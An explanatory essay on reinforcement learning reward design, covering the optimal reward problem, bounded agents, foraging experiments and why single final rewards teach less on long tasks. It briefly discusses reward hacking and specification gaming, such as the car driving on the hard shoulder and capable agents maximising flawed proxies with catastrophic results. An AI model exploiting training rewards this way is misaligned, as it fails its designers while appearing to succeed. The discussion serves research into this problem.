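# Why capable AI agents may still need auxiliary rewards on long tasks

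## The designer's objective, the agent's reward and the claim that they converge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, robots that walk in simulation and, more recently, language models that write code and solve mathematical problems. In the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto name two features that set it apart: the learner must discover by trial and error which actions earn reward, and the reward can come long after the action that earned it.

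Around 2010, a group of researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, showed that an agent with limited abilities can serve its designer better when its reward differs slightly from the designer's objective. They also expected this effect to fade as agents improved. If it does, developers of very capable systems can train on the designer's objective alone. The opposing view is that long, open-ended tasks keep even the best learners limited, so extra rewards remain useful and can still be exploited.

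### How an agent learns from reward

OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory course, defines most of the basic terms. The agent is the system that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule for picking actions, usually a set of probabilities over the possible ones. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. The reward is the number the agent receives at a step, and the return is the total over the episode, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the chance events in the policy and the environment.

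A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps between its start and its result. An arithmetic sum takes a few such steps, while a software project may take thousands.

Language models mostly learn from reward through policy-gradient methods. The model makes a batch of scored attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The simplest version, which the third part of the OpenAI course gives as working code, weights every action in an episode by the return of the whole episode, so a blunder in a winning game gets the same credit as the move that won it.

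*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for a simplified model that chooses among a fixed list of outputs. The number that sets an output's probability grows at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The probability of an excellent answer that the model almost never produces therefore rises very slowly.

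### Evaluation and guidance

A reward function evaluates behaviour, so that the designer can tell a good episode from a bad one, and guides it, because the learning algorithm pushes the policy towards whatever earns more reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, observe that conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both purposes, and they ask what a designer could gain by using two. The objective reward scores behaviour by what the designer wants. The agent reward is the function the agent trains on or plans with, and it may be the same as the objective reward but doesn't have to be.

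Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. Rewarding wins and penalizing losses matches that goal exactly, but it gives the program feedback only once per game. An extra reward for capturing the opponent's queen gives more frequent feedback, even though the designer doesn't care about capturing queens for its own sake.

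This goes against the standard advice of Sutton and Barto, who hold that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve and leave out how to achieve it. Sorg treats that as one end of a range, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and must work out how to get there. At the other end, the designer picks a policy in advance and gives 0 for each action that follows it and −1 for each action that doesn't. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead will then follow the policy, but the designer rarely knows the right policy beforehand. Rewarding queen captures falls between these extremes. Sorg expects less limited agents to do better with rewards closer to the pure goal.

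### The optimal reward problem

The formal version of the idea came from research on animal motivation. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) treat evolution as the designer, with reproductive success as its objective. Yet animals find food, sex and exploration rewarding in their own right. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best if its only aim were to leave as many descendants as possible. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating.

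For artificial agents, Bratman and colleagues state the optimal reward problem as follows. Fix an environment $M$, an agent $A$ and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that the designer could give it. Then choose

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A^{R},\, M \rangle}\left[\, U^{O}(h) \,\right]$$

Here $A^{R}$ is the agent running on reward $R$, and $h$ is the history of observations and actions produced when it interacts with the environment. $U^{O}(h)$ is the history's objective utility, meaning the objective reward averaged over its steps. The designer tries each candidate reward in the agent, scores the resulting behaviour by the objective reward alone, and keeps the candidate whose agent scores highest.

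The best agent reward therefore depends on the agent and the environment as well as on the designer's wishes. It cannot do worse than the objective reward if the objective reward is one of the candidates. Suppose the chess program wins 40 games in 100 when it trains on wins alone, 55 with a bonus for queens and 30 with a bonus for pawns. The designer keeps the queen bonus. If both bonuses had lowered the win rate, the designer would have kept the reward for wins alone, and the program would still win 40 games in 100.

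That guarantee is easy to overrate. It applies only to the true maximum, which Sorg grants designers will have to approximate in practice. It also doesn't account for the computation used in the search. Bratman and colleagues examined this because the same computation might have gone into improving the agent.

### Six kinds of agent

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) study which agents gain from a reward separate from the designer's objective by comparing the best agents a designer could build under different restrictions. A bounded agent is one whose computation, data, memory or learning method keeps it from the best possible behaviour on a given task. Sorg and colleagues describe an agent by its reward and its other settings, such as how quickly it learns or how many steps ahead it plans. These settings can be the designer's usual ones, the best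 within some practical limit, or the best with no limit. The paper uses "confounded" for the case where the agent's reward is the objective reward.

| | Fixed settings | Best settings within bounds | Best settings without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded reward | A: the conventional agent | B: the best bounded agent on the objective reward | C: the best unbounded agent on the objective reward |
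| Free choice of reward | D: the conventional agent with its best reward | E: the best bounded agent with its best reward | F: the best agent of all |

The designer's objective is the measure of performance for all six. Each move to the right or downwards gives the designer more options, so performance can only stay the same or improve. C does at least as well as B, E at least as well as B, and F at least as well as any of them. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments E does strictly better than B, meaning that a well-chosen reward makes up for some of the agent's limits.

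They add a second conjecture, about what happens when the limits go away, but the printed text mistakenly compares E with F instead of C with F. It predicts no difference between the pair because unbounded agents can maximise the objective return directly and so have no use for another reward. That reasoning fits C and F, which are both unbounded, but E is bounded. If E always matched F, a good choice of reward would cure every limitation an agent could have. In his thesis a year later, Sorg redrew the table with four agents and compared the two unbounded ones. Bratman and colleagues likewise restate the result as applying when the objective reward is available and the agent is unlimited relative to its environment. The best agent reward then achieves exactly what the objective reward achieves.

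In that form, the conjecture is almost self-evident. The unbounded set contains every possible mapping from histories to actions, including the best one, so C already behaves as well as any agent can and F cannot improve on that.

Sorg and colleagues draw the convergence claim from this: the best agent reward approaches the objective reward as agents become less bounded. As the set of available agents expands, they write, "the opportunity for internal rewards to help diminishes". The gain from a separate reward is the distance from B to E. E can do no better than F, and F can do no better than C, so the gain can never exceed the distance from B to C. That limit shrinks as better agents bring B closer to C, which supports their claim.

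The argument only sets an upper limit on the gain from a separate reward, though, and the gain can rise while that limit falls. Sorg and colleagues expect the gain to peak at some intermediate level of ability, because an agent that acts at random cannot use any reward, however well chosen. Making a weak agent somewhat stronger may therefore increase the value of a separate reward before reducing it. For an unlimited agent, other rewards may still do as well as the objective reward, but they no longer have any advantage over it.

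The phrase "relative to its environment" is a larger qualification. In one small foraging game that Sorg and colleagues built, a planner that looks eight steps ahead already counts as unbounded, but it would not in a bigger world. The convergence claim assumes that agents improve while the task stays fixed, whereas developers tend to give better agents harder tasks.

Singh and colleagues accept that a reward for fitness alone could be enough for an agent with a long enough life, an unchanging environment and a learning method guaranteed to reach the best policy. But they argue that fitness builds up over the agent's whole life, so it usually depends more on how efficiently the agent learns than on the policy it would eventually reach. Learning efficiency matters in the same way for a training run with a limited budget.

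Recent work suggests that the gap between the two rewards also matters for language models, not only in small grid worlds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly policy-gradient training raises the true reward. A reward can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a model slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the model is likely to produce, because the updates then become tiny. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a substitute reward with more variance could train a model better than the true reward did. They also prove that a reward that works well for one model may work badly for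 another, as one would expect if the best agent reward depends on the agent.

Shang and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the update rule described above. Suppose a model's average reward is 0.3. A mediocre answer worth 0.5, which the model gives a fifth of the time, gains at a rate of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A perfect answer worth 1, which the model gives once in a thousand attempts, gains at a rate of only 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007. Training therefore shifts the model towards the mediocre answer much faster, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring the mediocre answer below its true reward can then speed up progress on the true reward. Their proofs assume a simple model, a single prompt and exact updates, and 8 billion parameters is small compared with a frontier system. These results therefore establish that modern learners can be bounded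 in the relevant sense, but not how far this applies to the strongest ones.

### An objective that someone has to write down

Everything so far assumes that the designer already has the objective reward. Bratman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and distinguish their problem from inferring what a person wants from their behaviour or answers to questions. Sorg makes the same assumption but describes how easily it fails. In Sorg's example, a designer rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalises it for crashing, then finds it driving on the hard shoulder because the reward included no penalty for doing so.

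A designer's goals may not always be expressible as a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) gives the conditions under which they are, including when the designer and the agent are separate parties. The designer's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice, plus a fifth about how a preference between two futures carries over when the same step comes before both. One of the standard axioms requires the designer to compare any two outcomes, if only to call them equally good, so someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable fails it.

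In practice, developers of language models rarely have the true reward. As Shang and colleagues note, automatic rewards for mathematics usually leave the intermediate steps unchecked, and rewards for code rely on unit tests, which are never complete. Training "on the pure objective" then means training on a stand-in for it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer whose preferences are too complex to codify and an agent that maximises an approximation of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes produces catastrophic results, while simple or random behaviour is safe. With the right limit on its capability, the agent does valuable work. In the optimal reward problem, an agent given the objective reward serves its designer better as it becomes less limited, but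 an agent given a flawed stand-in can serve its designer worse.

### The opposing argument in five premises

The case against relying on convergence can be set out as follows.

1. A separate agent reward helps only agents that are limited relative to their task.
2. Long tasks with an outcome reward, a single reward at the end for the final result, limit learners. Successes are rare, each attempt is expensive, and it is hard to work out which of many actions deserves the credit.
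3. Rising capability moves this limit to longer tasks and does not remove it.
4. Working around the limit takes auxiliary rewards and curricula. An auxiliary reward is any reward added to the objective reward to help learning, such as credit for partial progress. A curriculum is a schedule that trains on shorter or easier tasks before longer or harder ones.
5. Auxiliary rewards and curricula remain exploitable: an agent can earn more of the training reward while serving the designer no better, or worse, which is known as reward hacking.

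Defenders of the convergence claim can accept the first premise, since their own case rests on it, and they can accept the second for today's systems. The disagreement is mostly about the third. The need for extra rewards is temporary if, at some level of ability, a final reward is enough for any task people set, but it will persist if tasks lengthen as fast as abilities grow.

The fourth premise needs its own evidence even if the first three hold. If only limited agents gain from a separate reward, it doesn't follow that all of them do. For some agents, the objective reward may be the best one available, and a better starting model or a larger training budget may help more than any change of reward. The fifth premise is also independent, since a developer could accept the other four and still think the exploitation is manageable.

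## Why a limited agent can do better with a different reward

The first premise is easiest to test in a task small enough that the experimenter can work out the best possible behaviour, using an agent whose limits the experimenter sets. If a separate reward helps only limited agents, it should help when the limits are tight and stop helping once they are loose enough not to matter.

### Planning a few steps ahead

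Sorg and colleagues ran this test in 2010 with a simulated bird that hunts for worms. Its world is a three-by-three grid, in which walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. The bird can move in four directions or eat, and it always observes its own position, the worm's position and whether it is hungry. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

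The agent learns from experience which action leads where, and then plans by looking $d$ steps ahead. It gives each action a score:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a') \right], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

Here $\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the learned estimate of how likely action $a$ in state $s$ is to lead to state $s'$, $R$ is the agent reward, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent takes the action with the highest score and breaks ties at random. The depth $d$ sets the agent's limit. At depth 0 every action ties, so the agent behaves randomly. Eight steps of look-ahead are enough to reach a reward from any position in this world, so an agent with depth 8 is effectively unlimited.

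Suppose the depth is 3, the bird is at the end of the top corridor and the worm is at the end of the bottom one. The trip takes six moves, so no three-step plan reaches the worm. Every action scores 0, so the bird wanders at random, often into walls, until it comes within range. The bird observes the worm's position, but its plans are too short to use it.

Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a different reward, with two parts:

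$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

The term $\phi_E(s)$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The count $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$, and the designer chooses the two weights $\beta$. The second part of the reward is a bonus that is zero if the agent took the same action in the same state one step ago, half its full value after two steps and nine tenths after ten. A bird that has just walked into a wall therefore gets no bonus for doing it again and does better to try another direction. It also gets little bonus for retracing its latest steps, so it tends to move towards places it hasn't visited for longer. This makes it search the grid systematically, even though it plans no further ahead than before.

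For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights by running the agent and counting worms. They then compared the best reward they found with the objective reward over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. The redesigned reward made no difference at depth 0, where the agent ignores its reward, or from depth 8 upwards, where the ordinary agent already played optimally. At depths 1 to 7 it helped a great deal. In some cases, an agent with the redesigned reward matched or beat an ordinary agent that planned two steps further ahead. With five actions available at each step, two more steps of exhaustive look-ahead can mean 25 times as many action sequences.

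Sorg explains in his thesis that the foraging experiments scored only long-run performance, so these gains don't come from faster learning. A planner limited to depth 3 always needs the extra reward, though people often defend such rewards as a temporary aid that gets a learner to the right behaviour sooner. The bonus also renews whenever the bird has been away from a place for a while, so the bird never stops exploring.

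### Planning with a wrong model

An agent can also be limited by what it observes and how it represents its world. In the next experiment, Sorg and colleagues hid the worm until the bird stood on the same square. They removed the limit on planning depth, but the agent treated its current observation as a full description of the world, so it kept no record of which corridors it had checked since its last meal. For comparison, an unbounded agent tracked where the worm could still be and planned accordingly.

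| Agent | Objective reward per step | Steps per worm (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 170 |
| Planner with the objective reward | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Planner with the redesigned reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 9 |

The planner with the objective reward did about 700 times worse than random behaviour. Sorg attributes this to the planner's model. The agent has learned from past meals that worms appear at certain squares, but its current observation doesn't show that it has just found such a square empty. The model keeps predicting food nearby, so the agent keeps trying the same place. The worm stays at the end of another corridor, because a new one appears only after the agent has eaten. A random agent wanders off and sometimes finds food. Perfect planning made matters worse because the agent consistently acted on a mistaken prediction.

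The redesigned reward used the same search bonus as before. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions not taken recently, so searching had nearly seven times the weight of eating, the designer's only goal. The search bonus had to be that large to override the false predictions of food. The model was no better at locating worms than before. The agent still did worse than the unbounded agent, as expected, since a reward for moving on is a crude replacement for remembering where one has looked.

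Sorg and colleagues found something similar in a world with a dark room, made up of two adjoining squares that the bird's location sensor cannot tell apart. The ordinary agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other, and it earned 0.0138 per step. With a reward that penalised places where the model's predictions kept failing, the bird took the long way round and earned 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. The same reward, with its weights unchanged, also worked well in another world, where a fan blew the bird off course and the model's predictions again failed. This is a small piece of evidence that a reward can suit a type of limitation and not just one map.

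### Counting the cost of finding the reward

None of these comparisons counts the computation spent on finding the reward, so Bratman and colleagues distinguish two claims. Weak mitigation means that some reward exists with which the agent serves the designer better than it does with the objective reward. Strong mitigation also charges for finding it. Let $A(\theta)$ be an ordinary agent with settings $\theta$, such as its planning depth, and let $CA(\theta)$ be the same agent with an added component $C$ that searches for a good reward while the agent runs. With a limit $\tau$ on computation, strong mitigation holds if

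$$\max_{\theta:\ \mathrm{cost}(CA(\theta)) \le \tau} U^O(CA(\theta)) \;>\; \max_{\theta:\ \mathrm{cost}(A(\theta)) \le \tau} U^O(A(\theta))$$

where $U^O$ now stands for expected objective utility. In words, the designer gets more by spending part of a fixed budget on improving the reward than by spending all of it on pursuing the objective reward.

The added component observes the objective reward and uses it to set the agent's reward. One version tries candidates from a fixed list, keeping each in place long enough to judge it. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) provides the method for another version. Because a planner turns a reward into behaviour by a fixed procedure, the method can estimate how a small change in the reward's weights would change the behaviour and therefore the objective return. It then shifts the weights in the direction that raises that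 return, within a single run.

Bratman and colleagues first tested this on a five-by-three foraging grid, with planning depths from 3 to 11. When the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallow planner that also searched for a reward did better than a deeper planner that didn't. With more time, the planner without reward search did better, and at depth 11 it acted optimally. This fits the convergence claim, because an agent that can plan far enough wastes any time it spends adjusting its reward.

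The crossover point varied widely between tasks. It came at about 8 milliseconds per decision in a larger foraging world, where the planner had a correct model and sampled possible futures instead of examining them all. When that planner had to learn its model, the agents that searched for a reward outperformed the ordinary agent at every setting tested, partly because the bonuses for exploring also improved the model. In a simulated taxi task, no single reward helped much, because a sensible subgoal depends on where the taxi and the passenger are. A version that chose a reward for each situation beat the ordinary agent below about 4 milliseconds per decision, but it did poorly when the planner had to learn its model.

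The largest test was the board game Othello, which has roughly $10^{28}$ possible positions on a standard board. The agents played against a fixed computer opponent, with an objective reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The searching component learned a weight for each square of the board and rewarded the planner for holding valuable squares. The extra computation nearly doubled the time per decision at the most demanding settings. But when both agents had equal time, the agent with the learned reward still played better because it needed fewer and shorter simulated games to find good moves.

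The Othello result is the strongest of the set because Bratman and colleagues designed the foraging worlds to suit their method, but not Othello. Both agents had the same time per decision, but the reward-learning agent could learn about one opponent over 30,000 games, while the ordinary planner started each game afresh. Some of the advantage may therefore come from learning across games, rather than from learning a reward in particular. Sorg's thesis partly addresses this with experiments in which learned rewards outperformed learned scores for the positions where look-ahead stops.

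### Too little data instead of too little computation

More computation does not help when an agent has too little experience. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that planned perfectly, but with models estimated from small samples. They kept the reward the same and changed how far ahead the agent looked. Sorg counts this as another way of giving an agent a goal different from the designer's.

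The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the agent looks. A reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, so an agent with a discount of 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead, and one with a discount of 0.6 looks between two and three. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount $\gamma$ that the agent plans with from the evaluation discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ that the designer uses to judge it. Intuitively, the two should match.

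The discount factor $\gamma$ that an agent plans with need not match the one used to evaluate it, for the same reason that a statistician with few data points should avoid an elaborate model. At $\gamma = 0$, the best policy takes the largest immediate reward in each state, regardless of where the model predicts actions will lead. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be best, depending on the model. In a problem with ten states and two actions per state, the number grows from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. An agent choosing among so many can easily pick one that looks best only because of accidents in its data.

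Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss, meaning how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one by the designer's measure. Suppose the agent has seen $n$ outcomes of every action in every state and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

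where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best at discount $\gamma$. The first term is the price of short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the price of trusting an inaccurate model, and it climbs steeply as the agent looks further ahead: for $R_{\max}=1$, the factor in front of the square root is 12.5 at $\gamma = 0.6$ and 20,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. More data shrinks only the second term, so the best planning horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

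In experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems of this size, the agents learned from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions and were evaluated with a discount of 0.99. The best planning discount averaged well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose with more data. With unlimited data it would reach the evaluation discount, just as the best reward in the worm world becomes the objective reward at depth 8. The pattern also appeared in a larger navigation task, where the planner had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures. Its best planning depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

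*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) refines the bound by accounting for the structure of the task. Planning only a short way ahead does little harm when the agent's actions barely influence what happens next, or when all states are about equally valuable. The analysis also supports shorter planning horizons for agents that observe only part of their world, like the bird when the worm was hidden.

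Short-sighted planning is not a general remedy for long tasks, because it works only when some reward is close enough for the agent to foresee. In Jiang and colleagues' random problems, every action brings some immediate reward, so a short-sighted agent still has something to guide it. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that looks three steps ahead can't foresee that reward until it is within three steps of the end, and until then it has no basis for choosing between actions.

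### Limits relative to a task

The same agent is more limited in a bigger world or, as another experiment in Sorg's thesis shows, with a shorter life. In the experiment, an agent in a six-by-six grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use a worm to catch a fish at a pond, worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn because the agent must carry the worm all the way to the pond without eating it.

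Sorg varied the agent's lifetime and searched for the best reward each time. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but it would have died before fishing made up for the time spent learning. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. An agent with the designer's preferences switched to fishing only when its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps. The same learner in the same grid would have had little trouble if the designer had cared only about worms, so an agent's limits also depend on the objective. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) builds the dependence on lifetime into the optimal reward problem by scoring a reward on everything the agent earns throughout training.

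The small worlds support premise one well, and the benefit peaks at intermediate ability, as Sorg and colleagues expected. They saw the lower end of this pattern again in a standard control problem, swinging up a two-jointed arm. A reward for height helped at every setting except the coarsest, where the learner represented the arm too crudely to use the reward.

However, small worlds cannot show where a modern system falls on that curve. Their designers knew the objective exactly, could run the agent as often as they liked and had only two or three weights to tune in most of the foraging tests. They also knew the cause of each failure, so they could tell what kind of reward to try. A developer on a year-long engineering project has none of these advantages. Later work applied the idea to learners closer to today's. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) trains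 a policy on the sum of the task reward and a learned extra reward, while adjusting the extra reward to increase the task reward the policy receives. This can improve the performance of learners that use policy gradients, the family of methods introduced earlier for language models.

Scale alone does not always remove the limit. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on fixed collections of recorded behaviour, with a reward only for reaching the goal. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all four of their hardest tasks, and every one failed completely at a task involving eight cubes. Making the model up to 35 times larger was not enough to master the tasks. Performance improved when they shortened the chain of steps over which the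 methods had to learn, for example by carrying value estimates back across many steps at once. They did this by changing the learning algorithm, without redesigning the reward, so the result shows that a long task can still limit a large learner but does not show that a different reward is the best remedy.

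## Why a single final reward teaches less as tasks get longer

Park and colleagues trained their robots on recordings, but language models usually learn from their own attempts, often with only an outcome reward. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,547 papers on long-running language-model agents and found a common pattern in which a single final reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the task gets longer.

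A single final reward teaches less on longer tasks for the three reasons in the second premise: successes are rare, it is unclear which actions deserve credit, and each attempt takes a lot of time and compute. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, guessing a password is a short task that almost always fails, while a long, easy task can succeed nearly every time and still take a lot of time and compute to practise.

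### How success rates fall with length

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) builds long tasks by chaining school arithmetic problems. In its example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. That answer sets the price of a wallet in the second problem, whose answer sets the length of some letters in the third. The model is rewarded only if its final answer is correct (1,040 pages a year), and a mistake in any of the three problems normally makes that answer wrong.

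Suppose a task has $n$ such steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ if it got all the earlier ones right. The whole attempt then succeeds with probability

$$s = p^n$$

An agent that gets 90% of steps right does well on short tasks and almost never finishes long ones.

| Steps | Chance of success | Average attempts per success | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
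| 10 | 35% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37,600 | 99.96% |

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step, every ten extra steps divide its chance of finishing the task by about 2.9, however long the task already is. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) illustrate how rare success can become with a simulated task that took more than 12 million attempts to produce one success. At 90% per step, a task of about 155 steps would take that many attempts on average.

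### When every attempt fails

A common way to train language models on outcome rewards is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the basic form for a group of $G$ attempts:

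$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 15/16 and each failure gets −1/16. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

If the success rate is 0.001, the probability that all 16 attempts fail is $0.999^{16}$, or about 98%, so nearly all the computation spent on that problem produces no update. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts. An algorithm that compared each attempt with a fixed expectation could still make the failed answers less likely, but ruling out 16 wrong answers provides little information about the right one.

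Fu and colleagues observed this on 382 hard mathematics problems. A model with 4 billion parameters had failed to solve each problem in 16 attempts, although it could solve them when it started from part of a solution. They then trained a model of that size with GRPO and an outcome reward, allowing about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The success rate within that length was 0.000 both before and after training, and only about 0.2% of the attempts could contribute to an update. The test was harsh because the problems were chosen for their difficulty, but it confirms that when successes are absent, the model fails to learn at all rather than just learning slowly.

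### How noise swamps the update

Even when some attempts succeed, chance has a large influence on the update. The simplest case is a policy gradient that weights each attempt by its reward, with one parameter that directly sets the probability $p$ of getting one particular step right. After a successful attempt, the method moves that parameter by the slope of $\log p$, which is $1/p$. After a failure the reward is zero, so the parameter stays where it is. Since success has probability $p^n$, the average movement and its variance are

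$$\text{mean} = p^n \cdot \frac{1}{p} = p^{n-1}, \qquad \text{variance} = p^{n-2}\left(1-p^n\right)$$

The squared signal-to-noise ratio is the square of the mean divided by the variance:

$$\frac{p^{2n-2}}{p^{n-2}(1-p^n)} = \frac{p^n}{1-p^n} \approx p^n \quad \text{when success is rare}$$

Averaging over a batch of $N$ attempts leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by $N$, so the squared ratio becomes about $N p^n$.

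Motwani and colleagues reach this result for a fuller model, in which each depth of the chain has its own parameters and the algorithm subtracts the average reward. Their squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the batch size times the probability of success. Fu and colleagues calculate the unsquared ratio for a single attempt and find that it falls as $p^{n/2}$. Squaring $p^{n/2}$ gives $p^n$, and a batch of $N$ attempts multiplies that by $N$, so the two results agree.

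Motwani and colleagues also work out what the noise costs. Let $J$ be the probability of success, $\nabla J$ the true direction and steepness of improvement, and $L$ a limit on how sharply that slope can change. With the best step size, one update improves $J$ on average by at least

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + 1/\text{SNR}^2}$$

where $\text{SNR}^2$ is the squared signal-to-noise ratio. The first factor is the improvement that a noiseless update would guarantee. Keeping half of it takes a squared ratio of 1, so the batch needs roughly $1/s$ attempts: 194 for the 50-step chain and 37,600 for the 100-step one. Keeping nine tenths takes nine times as many, or about 340,000 attempts for a single update on the 100-step chain.

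The noiseless improvement also shrinks. It depends on the square of the slope, which is $p^{2n-2}$ in the simple case, so with a 90% chance of success at each step, it is about 4,600 times smaller for 50 steps than for 10. Part of that drop reflects the lower starting success rate, but even relative to that rate, the improvement is about 68 times smaller. A bigger step size can make up for a shallow slope, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor.

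An experiment by Motwani and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on chains of five arithmetic problems and rewarded it for solving them. Its success rate on these chains fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. The training did have some effect, since the model's success rate on chains of two rose from 35% to 43%.

### Which steps mattered

Credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure, can be hard even when successes are common. Imagine a task with 100 decisions, each between two options that the agent picks equally often. Only one decision affects the result. One of its options guarantees success and the other guarantees failure, so half of all attempts succeed. The other 99 decisions are choices such as what to name a variable.

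With the average reward subtracted, a success makes all 100 choices in that attempt more likely by the same amount, and a failure makes them all less likely. Every attempt therefore pushes the agent towards the right option on the decision that matters. On the other 99 decisions, the pushes go in random directions and cancel out only gradually. After 100 attempts, the typical net push on an irrelevant decision is still a tenth of the push on the relevant one, and the combined noise from all 99 is about as large as the signal. The squared signal-to-noise ratio for $N$ attempts is therefore about $N/99$. To keep this ratio constant in this example, the batch must grow in proportion to the number of decisions, which is much slower than the exponential growth that rare successes cause.

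A single final reward also discards information from failed attempts. In the 50-step chain with 90% reliability per step, an agent that fails completes nearly nine steps correctly on average before its first mistake. Those steps receive the same outcome reward as the mistake. Zhang cites work suggesting that only a small fraction of an agent's decisions are decisive, and adds that these are often recognisable only in hindsight.

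Hindsight is also limited when an agent's record leaves out part of what happened. Zhang describes a case in which a hidden condition always determines which of two tools an agent uses, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The record fits the possibility that the first tool would always have worked and the second only half the time, but it fits the reverse equally well, so no analysis of the record can determine which tool is better. An agent that chooses between the tools at random will eventually learn each tool's average value, but that takes more attempts.

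Results from Fu and colleagues suggest that rare success is only part of the problem in practice. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on artificial word problems of three lengths, using an outcome reward and the same budget of 400 million training tokens for each length.

| Operations in the problem | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
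| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% |

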